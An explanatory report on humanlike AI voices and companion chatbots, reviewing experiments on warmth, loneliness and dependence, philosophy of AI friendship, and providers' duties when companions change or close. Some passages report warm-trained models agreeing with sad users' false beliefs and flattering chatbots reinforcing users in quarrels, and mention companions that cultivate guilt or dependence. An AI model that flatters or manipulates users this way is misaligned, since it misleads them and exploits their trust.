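Users also give companies personal information. Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for a business model in which companies collect data on people's behaviour and profit from predicting and influencing what they do next. Olof-Ors and Smit argue that humanlike chatbots serve this model in four ways. Users confide more, so the data is more intimate and accurate. They depend on the chatbot for more things, which gives the company more occasions to collect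 data. The character obscures the company's role, because users feel they are dealing with June rather than a corporation. And users who feel attached will resist regulation, because a change to the software feels like an attack on a friend.

Evidence is mixed on whether humanlike design leads people to confide more. Akbulut and colleagues describe users who told a companion chatbot things they would normally tell only a partner or close friend. But they also report that humanlike robots in healthcare can make patients ashamed and less willing to share important information, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that people confide in chatbots because they aren't human. A warm manner may encourage people to confide, while a very humanlike one discourages them. If so, a company that wanted personal data would make its assistant warm but keep it well short of fully humanlike.

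To support their claim about regulation, Olof-Ors and Smit cite Replika, whose users protested in 2023 when the company removed erotic content. Some said their companion had had a "lobotomy". The protest shows that attachment can make a product hard to change, but it was directed at a company's decision, and users can have good reasons to object when a company takes away something they value.

Olof-Ors and Smit go too far when they call the main purpose of chatbots profit through data extraction and behavioural modification. That description fits a service funded by targeted advertising much better than one funded by subscriptions. They propose, among other things, removing personality traits, avatars and personal pronouns, and banning the use of messages for targeted advertising. They concede that relationships with chatbots might turn out to be as fulfilling as those between people, in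 which case preventing them could be a mistake. The advertising ban would still make sense, because people who find these relationships fulfilling have even more to lose if a company sells access to what they say in them.

### Making developers justify each feature

Evan Selinger's essay for the Blog of the APA proposes a precautionary rule that an AI system should have only the humanlike qualities it needs to do its main job well. Under this rule, a developer who wants to add another should credibly explain why it is beneficial and doesn't create undue risks. Selinger accepts that ChatGPT would defeat its purpose if it were so robotic that it put people off, but he doesn't want it to claim to be anyone's friend.

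The rule gives sensible results for the weather forecast. An "um" that covers a delay has a function. Remembering that the user got soaked on Tuesday might help her decide about the umbrella, but "I hated that" adds nothing to the forecast. For an AI companion, however, the developer can say that affection is the main job, so the rule would restrict companions least, even though they pose the greatest risk. The rule works only if someone other than the developer decides what counts as a benefit, and if longer conversations alone don't count as one.

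Akbulut and colleagues make a similar proposal but think no standard formula can weigh every feature. They ask whether harms should count for more than benefits, and whether developers should rule out any feature that could do severe harm. They also note that some cues come from the training data unplanned. Developers won't write justifications for cues they didn't plan, such as a sigh the model picked up from recordings, so they would also have to test the finished product for them.

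A uniform rule would be easier to enforce. Schneier (2025), in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, proposes that every talking AI use a ring modulator, a device that gave the Daleks their voices in *Doctor Who*. It multiplies the voice by a slow, regular wave, which adds a buzz. Schneier suggests a frequency of 30 to 80 hertz and a strength of at least 20 per cent. A 50-line program was enough to produce samples. Unlike a spoken notice, the buzz is audible within a second and in any language. Schneier admits that scammers would ignore the rule, but most synthetic speech comes from large companies that could follow it.

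Schneier says that the effect leaves speech intelligible, but he reports no listening tests, and people with hearing loss may find it harder to follow. A student of French needs to hear the language as French people speak it. The rule would also need an exception for people who have lost their voices to illness and speak through a synthetic copy, because it would harm them most. But a machine-like sound isn't always a drawback. Many blind people choose plainly robotic voices for their screen readers because these stay clear at very high speeds.

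The buzz is less certain to protect anyone's trust. It would have helped the receptionist who mistook Duplex for a person. But the Stanford participants were polite to plain text on a screen, and Lee and Nass's synthetic voices influenced people who had just heard how artificial the voices were. Even with the buzz, June could say "I missed you" and book the more expensive hotel.

Selinger's rule requires evidence about particular features, and researchers have shown how to get it. In a trial published in 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues gave some Australian care home residents with dementia a robotic seal called Paro, and others the same seal with its robotic features switched off. The working robot improved mood and reduced agitation compared with usual care, but it did better than the switched-off seal only at getting residents to engage with it. A developer could test June's sighs the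 same way, by removing them for some users and checking a month later whether those users were any worse off.

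## What experiments show about warmth and dependence

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a test close to this one on ChatGPT's voice mode. For a month, some people talked to an expressive version, some talked to a flat one, and others typed. The people who talked to the expressive version did not end up the loneliest or most dependent, though several features of the trial made it hard to detect harm from a warm voice.

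### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Both voices ran on GPT-4o and differed only in the system prompt, which instructed the engaging voice to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and express feelings openly, and the neutral voice to be "formal, composed, and efficient". The text version kept ChatGPT's usual manner.

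The researchers also varied the topic. Some participants could talk about anything, some got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, and some got an impersonal one, such as explaining inflation to a child.

The table gives the main results in points on each questionnaire's scale. The comparisons with text hold daily minutes constant. The last column shows the difference associated with one standard deviation more daily use (roughly 2.7 minutes, judging by the paper's confidence intervals).

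| Outcome (scale) | Starting average | Neutral voice against text | Engaging voice against text | More daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | 2.22 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with friends and family (0–5) | 3.23 | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | 1.45, after a week | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.11 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | 1.20, after a week | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

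People who used the voices had slightly better outcomes than those who used text, but the differences were tiny. On the eight-question loneliness questionnaire, a gap of 0.03 is about what would result if one person in four changed one answer by one step. The largest difference, in dependence, was about a sixth of a standard deviation. Topic made about as little difference. People with personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier and slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

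Even these small advantages may not be real. The regression behind them has 4,896 degrees of freedom, but with 981 people it should have about 972, so it seems to have counted each participant five times. That would make its margins of error about half as wide as they should be. A second analysis in the same paper accounts for repeated answers from the same person and finds no significant difference between text and either voice on any of the four outcomes.

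Holding minutes of use constant also makes the voices look better. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, and critics worry about warm voices because they prolong use. If the extra 1.8 minutes raised dependence as much as the last column suggests, they would cancel about two-thirds of the engaging voice's advantage. The safest conclusion is that a month with either voice made very little difference to the average participant.

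On average, participants in the trial became slightly less lonely and had slightly less contact with other people. It is unclear whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every participant used it and the time of year could have had the same effect.

### Why heavy users fared worse

Participants who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less in touch with other people. This correlation does not show that heavier use caused these outcomes, because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to continue after the first five minutes.

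If a woman's partner leaves her in the second week, she may start talking to ChatGPT for half an hour a night, and she will probably be lonelier in the fourth week whether or not the talking harms her. The regression adjusts for how lonely she was on the first day, but that can't account for a breakup that happened later.

In the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that the link between isolation and use is partly due to isolation leading people to use ChatGPT more. People who had less social contact at the start later used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). People who used it for longer also tended to have declining social contact (−0.22), which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation between people. Isolated people may talk to ChatGPT more and become more isolated as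 a result. To find out, researchers would have to assign some people five minutes of use a day and others forty.

Because the researchers assigned each participant a voice, the trial shows that the voices lengthened use, but it doesn't show that longer use hurt anyone. It also provides little evidence about very heavy use, since participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and even the heaviest user averaged under 28.

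### Why the engaging voice did so little harm

The text group was a poor baseline for testing warmth, because ChatGPT's ordinary typed replies were already warm. An automatic classifier found empathy in 47 per cent of them, 43 per cent of the engaging voice's replies and 29 per cent of the neutral voice's. People also disclosed more about themselves when typing, perhaps because nobody could overhear. The trial had no text version with a formal, composed tone, so it can't separate the effect of hearing a voice from the effect of what the voice said.

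The engaging voice also led to more small talk, while people tended to ask the neutral one for advice. Fang and colleagues found that heavy users of the neutral voice had less social contact and more problematic use than heavy users of text. They did not find this for heavy users of the engaging voice. They suggest that a distant manner may itself harm people who want support. That is possible, but this comparison also depends on how long participants chose to use the assistant.

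The engaging voice also wasn't much like June. Participants didn't choose it, most had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, and the prompt didn't tell it to act as a friend or lover. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analysed the 981 who met the requirements, which excluded anyone who skipped three days in a row. The results therefore leave out people who stopped because the assistant bored or upset them.

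The companion paper's data may explain why many people suspect voice in particular. In a sample of about 400,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection, were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. That pattern did not clearly appear in the trial, where people couldn't choose between them. People who want an emotional conversation apparently tend to pick voice, so critics who blame voice for its users' attachment may have the causation backwards. It is still unknown how an expressive voice affects the people who seek it out.

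OpenAI employees co-wrote both papers, and the company has an interest in the results. But the researchers registered their questions in advance, and both abstracts report the unflattering correlation with heavy use.

### Turning warmth up and down

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied warmth much more precisely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship, through humour, simulated emotion, self-disclosure and interest in the user. They added or subtracted this direction in measured amounts to make five versions of one model, from cold and formal to very eager for closeness. They then had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday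 for four weeks.

Participants who used the warmer versions became more attached than those who used the colder ones. On 100-point scales, they scored 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended, 10 points higher on feeling understood and 6 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. They also saw the model as considerably more like a friend, but no more helpful.

The effects peaked at half strength. People liked the full-strength version less and became less attached to it. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at a little over a quarter of full strength, and that models were becoming more relationship-seeking each year. If that continued, ordinary assistants would move towards half strength, where people became most attached.

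The appeal of warmth also faded. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. A company that chose between them based on first impressions would overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth. Sadness at parting, however, increased over the month. Kirk and colleagues interpret these opposite trends as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern also seen in addiction.

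Twenty-three per cent of participants were classified as wanting the model more while liking it less. Many people will show this pattern by chance, because it only requires one rating to drift up while another drifts down. Comparing the versions is therefore more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. For every 11 people given a warm version that discussed emotional topics instead of a cold version that discussed politics, about one more did.

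Yet warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The difference in emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. The difference in social health, which combined loneliness and social ties, was 0.04 and not statistically significant. Over a month, the warm versions therefore made people slightly more attached, with no detectable benefit or harm on average.

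### Relief from loneliness

Shorter experiments have found more favorable results for AI companions. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured how lonely people felt before and after a single session. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People underestimated how much it would help. In a further study, a companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week.

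One experiment tested the effect of warmth by comparing an AI companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a chatbot that could do only basic tasks. The companion appeared to ease loneliness mainly because its simulated empathy made people feel heard. Its competence in conversation mattered less.

The human in these comparisons was a stranger, which is a low standard. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review, describes another experiment in which people texted daily with either a chatbot or a randomly chosen peer. Texting with the peer reduced loneliness more, but the peers had an advantage because they had first met briefly in person. The review also cites a six-week study in which a wellness companion app improved college students' wellbeing compared with students who didn't get it. That app had a purpose other than keeping people company,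 and its makers may have designed it quite differently from a companion that earns money from long conversations.

These findings don't really contradict Kirk and colleagues, who also found that warm versions lifted people's mood after a conversation, by about 2.5 points out of 100. A pleasant chat can improve an evening without changing how many friends someone has. *Living with AI Companions*, published in 2026, reports that sustained companionship predicts lower wellbeing, by way of less contact with people. Prediction isn't causation, though, because people whose friends have drifted away may turn to a companion for that reason. (Whether relief from loneliness amounts to friendship is a question for the next section.)

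### Two weeks without AI

The best way to find out whether using AI makes people lonely is to assign its use at random. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and paid them to do so. Software blocked more than thirty assistants.

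Those who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, though only 442 of the participants answered that survey. The participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected a break to help, so these self-reports warrant some caution.

Warmth probably had little to do with it. Eighty-four per cent of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3 per cent of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have typed. An assistant can displace company simply by being useful, and Schneier's robotic buzz would not prevent that. The trial suggests that removing the warmth would leave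 part of the problem in place, though it isn't evidence against humanlike voices.

### How researchers measure dependence

In this report, emotional dependence means relying on an agent for support so heavily that its absence causes distress or the reliance harms other parts of life. Fang and colleagues measured it with five statements adapted from a scale about dependence on other people. The statements include "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" and a claim that losing access would be unbearable.

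The scale's wording fits desperate romantic attachment better than what someone might feel after a week of using ChatGPT. Most participants disagreed with nearly every item, so the average started at 1.45 on a scale whose minimum is 1. Such a scale can identify a few people with serious problems, but it barely registers mild attachment and leaves almost no room for one version to score lower than another. The first measurement also came after a week of use, so any attachment that formed in the first few days became part of the baseline.

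The scale for problematic use has a different weakness because it mixes clear harms, such as losing sleep, with statements such as "I progressively spend more time on the chatbot", which could describe a contented language learner. The measure of social contact asks how many friends and relatives people have heard from recently, feel at ease with and could call on for help. It may not change much in four weeks, since few people gain or lose a confidant that quickly.

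Kirk and colleagues had participants rate their sadness on a 100-point scale, which can detect much smaller changes. That may be why they found an effect of warmth when the MIT and OpenAI trial did not. But feeling sad when something enjoyable ends, as many people do when they finish a novel, isn't dependence.

The researchers also tested behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end of the study, and 44 per cent did. The odds were twice as high after a month as after one session, which suggests that politeness wasn't the whole explanation. However, a goodbye evidently doesn't always express fondness, since people also said it fairly often to the coldest version, and 16 per cent of those who did felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions.

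Taking the assistant away tests the definition more directly. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without it had no significant effect on people's emotional state, which is some evidence that the typical user doesn't suffer without it. But everyone in that trial had agreed to stop in exchange for $40 a week, and anyone who found the idea unbearable would presumably have declined. The participants in all three large trials were adults, and the longest exposure was about a month, so the average results are a poor guide to how a lonely twelve-year-old might be affected, or a widower who has talked to the same companion every night for two years.

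### Warm models make more mistakes

Warmth could also harm users by making answers worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the content the same, and trained five language models on the rewritten replies. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model questions with known answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

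The warm versions made more errors on every kind of question. The average increase was 7.4 percentage points, from original error rates of between 4 and 35 per cent, and it was largest in medicine, at 8.6 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. (The abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, a range that the plain questions don't reach on average.)

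Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same replies. These cold versions did about as well as the original models or better, ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. Apart from the smallest one, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem. Telling a model to be warm in its system prompt had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

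The cold control is persuasive, and the final version of the paper strengthened it by adding GPT-4o to the two models covered in the first version, released in 2025. The final version also reported early signs that warm models are too ready to take the user's side when giving personal advice. But the paper's definition of warmth included "validating language". A model that has learned to validate people will agree with them more, so some of the sycophancy may follow from the definition. A doctor can be kind to a frightened patient without agreeing with him, and the paper leaves open whether training on examples like this would avoid the trade-off.

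The experiment changed the models' words and not their sound, which matters for voice assistants. In GPT-Live, a separate text model works out the difficult answers, so a gentle voice could in principle deliver a blunt, accurate answer. A developer who also makes the words warm should recheck the answers, particularly those to sad users, who may be the least inclined to question them.

The table sets out the main claims and the best experiment on each.

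| Claim | Best study | Size of effect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expressive voice prolongs use | Fang and colleagues | 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text | How much is due to the sound and how much to the words |
| An expressive voice increases dependence | Fang and colleagues | None found; 0.11 points lower than text on a five-point scale at equal use, and no significant difference in a second analysis | People who choose such a voice, and companion apps |
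| Heavy use makes people lonelier | Phang and colleagues, with Fang and colleagues | 0.03 points on a four-point scale per standard deviation of use | Which causes which |
| Relationship-seeking replies increase attachment | Kirk and colleagues | 6 points out of 100 in sadness at parting; no effect on health | Speech, and anything beyond a month |
| Companions relieve loneliness | De Freitas and colleagues | About as much as talking to another person, after one session | Whether relief lasts beyond a week |
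| Giving up AI reduces loneliness | Zhao and colleagues | 0.10 standard deviations after two weeks | The part played by warmth, and people unwilling to stop |
| Training for warmth reduces accuracy | Ibrahim and colleagues | 7.4 points more errors; 11.9 with sad users | Training that rewards warmth and accuracy together |

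## Friendship and love with an artificial partner

Suppose a woman talks to June, her AI companion, most evenings, and none of the usual objections applies to her. She knows June is a program and doesn't believe it misses her. She pays the ordinary price, sleeps well and sees her friends as often as before. Her answers to the questionnaires from the MIT and OpenAI trial would show no problems. If she calls June a friend, a critic could still say that she is using the wrong word, or that June's maker should not have encouraged her to use that word.

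### What friendship requires

Aristotle distinguished friendships of pleasure, usefulness and virtue. Tennis partners may care mainly about the game, and colleagues about the favours they exchange, whereas virtue friends value each other's character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship*, almost every account requires friends to care about each other for the other's sake. Accounts also often include intimacy and shared activity, and many philosophers add some equality between the friends.

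June falls furthest short on mutual care. It can act for the woman's good by telling her to take an umbrella, but a friend would also be pleased if she stayed dry, and nobody has good reason to think June would be. The woman can't do much for June's sake either, because June has no exams to pass and never falls ill. But people can love someone who doesn't love them back, whereas the encyclopedia calls unrequited friendship "senseless". So the woman might really love June even if June can't be her friend.

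June does better at shared activity, since a voice assistant can keep a user company while they cook, drive or practise Italian. But friends do things partly for the sake of doing them together, whereas June would practise Italian with anyone who asked.

Philosophers disagree about what intimacy is. Some think it comes from exchanging confidences, and June has none to offer unless it invents them. Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett put more weight on how friends direct and interpret each other. A friend might take someone to an opera she wouldn't have chosen and get her to like it, or point out a stubborn streak she had never noticed. June can suggest an opera and comment on the woman's character, but its comments are worth little if it was trained to flatter everyone.

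Friends are supposed to be honest about what they are really like, as well as about facts. June's character depends partly on a system prompt that the woman never sees. The relationship is also unequal in both directions, since June may have a record of everything the woman has told it, and she can mute, reset or rename it.

The user is free to leave, at least if June doesn't beg her to stay, but June can't leave her. Jean-Paul Sartre observed in *Being and Nothingness* (1943) that a lover doesn't want to possess an automaton and hopes to be loved by someone free. June's presence each night shows only that the subscription is active, whereas a friend who keeps turning up could have spent the evening elsewhere.

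These standards may be too strict. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) contrasts Aristotle's view with the Epicurean one, on which a friend is someone whose presence reduces fear and increases wellbeing, and goodwill may not have to be mutual. Prescott and Robillard (2020), in *Are friends electric?*, point out that people value many unequal relationships, including those with pets. This is a good reply to the claim that friends must be equals, but a weaker one to the claim that they must care about each other, because a dog presumably does care about its owner.

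### Danaher's case for robot friends

Danaher argued in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019) that robots can plausibly be virtue friends. The argument extends his ethical behaviourism, which judges feelings by behaviour, to friendship. If a robot did everything a friend does, and did it as well, people would have the same grounds for calling it a friend. Danaher accepts that present robots aren't good enough but regards this as a technical problem that engineers might solve.

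Some people expect a robot to put its manufacturer first. He replies that human friends also betray and manipulate each other, so a robot that did so would not be much worse.

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, gives a good reason to doubt this. A friend who hears about the woman's divorce and rings her every week has taken on a commitment, and if she stops, the woman can ask her why. June may ask about the divorce just as faithfully until its maker changes the persona. The woman can then complain to June, but June didn't make the decision and can't reverse it. Lange thinks the problem would remain even if June performed care flawlessly, because it lies in who controls June, not in how June behaves.

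Ordinary outside influence doesn't raise the same objection. Parents who hire a nanny set her hours and can dismiss her, but they can't give her a new temperament overnight. Lange also exempts a companion that runs on the user's own computer under her control. But that control makes the inequality worse, because the user could edit June whenever June disagreed with her. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* summarises Henrik Sætra's view that love with robots is "deficient" because it rests on power, convenience and control. To escape both criticisms, June would need a character that neither the company nor the user could rewrite at will. A company could hardly promise that, because it would still have to fix dangerous behaviour.

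Danaher's fallback position is easier to accept. He says that even if robots can't be virtue friends, they can be friends of pleasure or usefulness, and that most human friendships also fall short of the ideal. A strict Aristotelian could object that even friends of this kind, such as tennis partners, should care a little about each other. In everyday speech, though, the woman who calls June a friend isn't using the word much more loosely than someone who calls a favourite book an old friend.

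### Counterfeit friends and undemanding ones

Elder (2016) asks readers to choose between two lives, knowing they will forget the choice. In one, as in the film *The Truman Show*, their friends are actors who never exploit or betray them but don't care about them. In the other, their friends are what they seem to be. Elder expects most people to choose the real friends, which suggests they want more than the feeling of having friends. Aristotle thought faking friendship was worse than counterfeiting coins, and Elder applies this view to nursing homes that let lonely, confused residents believe a robot is their friend.

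A commenter on Elder's essay objected that the choice is rigged because the two lives feel identical and one has something extra, so anyone who thinks real friendship might matter in itself will pick the life that has it. Elder replied that people also care about their friends' motives, and that the simplest explanation for both preferences is that people value being cared about. Another commenter thought that the realistic alternative for many residents was no friend at all. Elder conceded that deceiving them might sometimes be the best option, but maintained that it would still be morally bad in some respect.

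The counterfeiting argument barely applies to the woman who talks to June, because Elder is concerned with people who don't know the friendship is false. Elder sees nothing wrong with Monopoly money until someone uses it to convince confused patients they are getting paid. In a thesis on friendship with robots, Hornsby similarly distinguishes users who believe a robot is their friend from those who pretend it is. Hornsby calls the believers delusional and describes the others as playing an imaginative game.

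Sherry Turkle's criticism applies even to a user who knows the facts. In *Alone Together* (2011), Turkle warned that sociable robots may offer "the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship". Friends disagree, ring at bad moments and need help moving house, and Turkle sees putting up with this as part of friendship. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) quotes a Replika user who liked being free of such demands. People come with "baggage, attitude, ego", the user said, but "a robot has no bad updates".

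A related worry is that people who get used to effortless affection will lose the patience and skill that human relationships need. The philosopher Shannon Vallor warned in 2016 about "frictionless" relationships with machines. Manzini and colleagues, including Vallor, later suggested that an assistant that always agrees gives people no reason to question themselves, and that they may come to expect constant agreement from other people too.

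Myra Cheng and colleagues found some support for this in 2025. People who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right, and less willing to repair the relationship, than people whose chatbot didn't flatter them. This was the effect of a single conversation. Flattery is also not the same as affection, and an affectionate companion could still tell someone that she owes her sister an apology.

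Some of these criticisms are claims about what is worth having, and others are predictions. The table separates them and adds a hopeful prediction from Danaher's essay.

| Claim | Kind | What would count for or against it |
|---|---|---|
| A false friend makes a life worse even if nobody finds out (Elder) | Value | What people still prefer after hearing the objections |
| Company without demands lacks much of what makes friendship good (Turkle) | Value | Whether people who have had both agree |
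| Undemanding companions make people less patient with each other (Vallor) | Prediction | How people handle quarrels after a year with an agreeable companion or a challenging one |
| Companions take the place of human friends | Prediction | How often people see friends when researchers assign them a companion or none |
| Treating robots kindly makes people kinder to each other (Danaher) | Prediction | Whether people help strangers more after months with a humanlike robot |

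Even if the gloomy predictions turned out to be false, the woman could still accept that June is not as good as a friend. That would be a reason for her to keep her friends, but it would not mean that talking to June is wrong, just as the pleasures of playing chess against a person do not make it wrong to play against a computer.

### The case for artificial company

Without June, a housebound man with no visitors may have no one to talk to. The experiments found that companions can relieve loneliness for a while, and some users report much greater benefits. In a 2024 study, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Nobody can check what those students would otherwise have done, and people whom Replika had failed were probably less likely to be in the sample. But critics who want to abolish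 companions have to take such reports seriously.

Danaher adds that machines could improve some friendships between people. A father who depends on his daughter for every meal and errand can't easily meet her as an equal. If a robot did some of these tasks, they might spend more of their time together as friends.

Companions might also help anxious people practise socialising. Cognitive behavioural therapists treat social anxiety partly by getting people to do what they fear, such as starting a conversation with a stranger, and find out that it goes better than expected. Rehearsing with June could make that step easier, but June never looks bored or walks away, so rehearsal alone doesn't test the fear. The abstract of Elder's *Robot Friends for Autistic Children* describes a similar trade-off. The robots seem to help because they are so friendly, but some children may come to prefer them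 to people. Elder concludes that careful design and responsible use can reduce this risk.

Therapists have reason to be wary of a companion that is always available. They try to limit how much they reassure anxious clients, because the relief is brief and the client soon needs more. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companions, reports that constant reassurance can lead to this kind of reassurance seeking or become a substitute for other people. Manzini and colleagues suggest that developers learn from the norms of therapy, which combine friendliness with some emotional distance. In November 2025, the American Psychological Association advised people not to rely on chatbots in place of a qualified professional.

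Users of companion chatbots tend to view them more positively than non-users do. Lange cites research by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano in which users said their social lives had benefited, while non-users expected harm. Users know the product better, but they are also the people who liked it enough to keep using it.

Adults' choices deserve considerable respect here. Some people want a companion because it isn't human, and they needn't justify that preference. Manzini and colleagues leave room for this by asking only whether a relationship with an assistant is inappropriate. They propose four minimum values. The relationship should generally do the user more good than harm (benefit), leave her room to develop as a person (flourishing) and leave her decisions her own (autonomy). If the developer has led her to depend on it for certain needs, it should also meet them (care). June could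 satisfy all four without being anyone's friend. However, it would have to stop saying "I missed you", because Manzini and colleagues hold that developers should not deliberately create emotional dependence, and they give this kind of message as an example.

Developers should have to justify a cold manner as well as a warm one. A cold manner may have harmed some heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial, and it might deter someone who is nervous about asking about a lump.

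### When a companion seems to need its user

Some users come to feel they owe their companion something. Turkle saw this in children with Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s that "died" if their owners neglected them. She also described Miriam, a 72-year-old woman who was sad about her son and comforted Paro, the robotic seal, because she thought it was sad too. Danaher's essay for the IEET describes soldiers in Iraq who gave a bomb-disposal robot called Boomer a military funeral with a 21-gun salute. Many AI companions, unlike Boomer, actively encourage such loyalty.

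Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 Reddit posts about Replika and mental health, and found users who felt that their companion had needs and emotions they had to attend to. This burden can range from a light one, such as saying goodnight, to a heavy one, such as staying up because the companion sounds lonely. Hiniker recommends that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully.

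A company can't easily defend making June seem needy. If June has no needs, the user feels guilty for no reason while the company gains from the user's time. If June did have needs, the company would have built something that suffers whenever the user goes to bed, and left the user to deal with it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) recommends that designers make companions secure and undemanding. It also warns that people's protectiveness could create pressure to grant companions rights, whether or not designers think the companions warrant them.

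### What providers owe when a companion changes or ends

Lange compares the maker of a companion to a financial firm that trains its advisers to win clients' deep personal trust. The firm can't later say it never promised anything, because it encouraged the reliance and profited from it. He concludes that, unless something outweighs it, it is wrong for a company to cultivate the expectations of a personal relationship while keeping the power to rewrite the companion's side of it. Telling users that June is a program doesn't remove the company's duty, since they can know this and still expect June to be there next week.

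Lange wants companies to give notice of changes that alter a companion's personality, submit those changes to independent review, and let users take their history with them. If the companion June says, "I'll always be here for you," the company should be willing to keep that promise or stop June from making it. Manzini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering users who depend on an assistant for practical help. They imagine a visually impaired man who doesn't sign up for a support programme because his assistant already guides him around the city. If the developer withdraws the assistant, it has a duty to limit the harm.

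Replika's users had no such protection in February 2023, when its maker, Luka, removed sexual role-play. That month, Italy's data protection authority had ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the company didn't check users' ages. Users found that their partners of months or years had suddenly become "cold" and "distant", and moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide prevention services. In March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version. Lange argues that reversing an update is not reconciliation, because it is only another product decision. That may be true, but many users probably cared more about getting their partner back. The reversal suggests that Luka could have let existing adult users keep the earlier version from the start.

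People can become just as attached to a general assistant, as some did to GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) notes that earlier research on the loss of AI companions had focused mainly on dedicated apps and robots. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, a Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described the old model as "like a friend of my heart" and said they had "cried all morning". Others simply thought that the new model reasoned badly. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that campaigners using the hashtag #keep4o called its successors "cold" and "soulless". Lange would hold OpenAI to a weaker version of the same duty, because the company could foresee that people would use ChatGPT as a companion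 and allowed it.

A duty to preserve a companion can't be absolute. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, a notice period would only have prolonged the harm. One researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* considers users' attachment a safety concern because they may fight to keep a model that its developer has reason to retire. OpenAI owed its users time to prepare, an honest explanation and a copy of their conversations, but not permanent access to the same model.

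Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that the platform would close if nobody made a suitable offer. It reminded them that they could export their data or delete their accounts, and linked to a page of support resources. This was much better than what Replika's users got in 2023, but less than a therapist's clients can expect. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists should offer counselling before they end treatment, and suggest other providers where appropriate.

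The platform found a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which opened with a bid of $10 million. The company was formed in November with backing from the investment firm Octave Advisors. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale. They said the data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors.

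According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai with a bid of more than $32 million. The buyer plans to keep the platform running and preserve users' characters and chat histories. It will not receive the accounts of under-18s, but this can't protect children who gave a false age unless Character.ai has identified them. The court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

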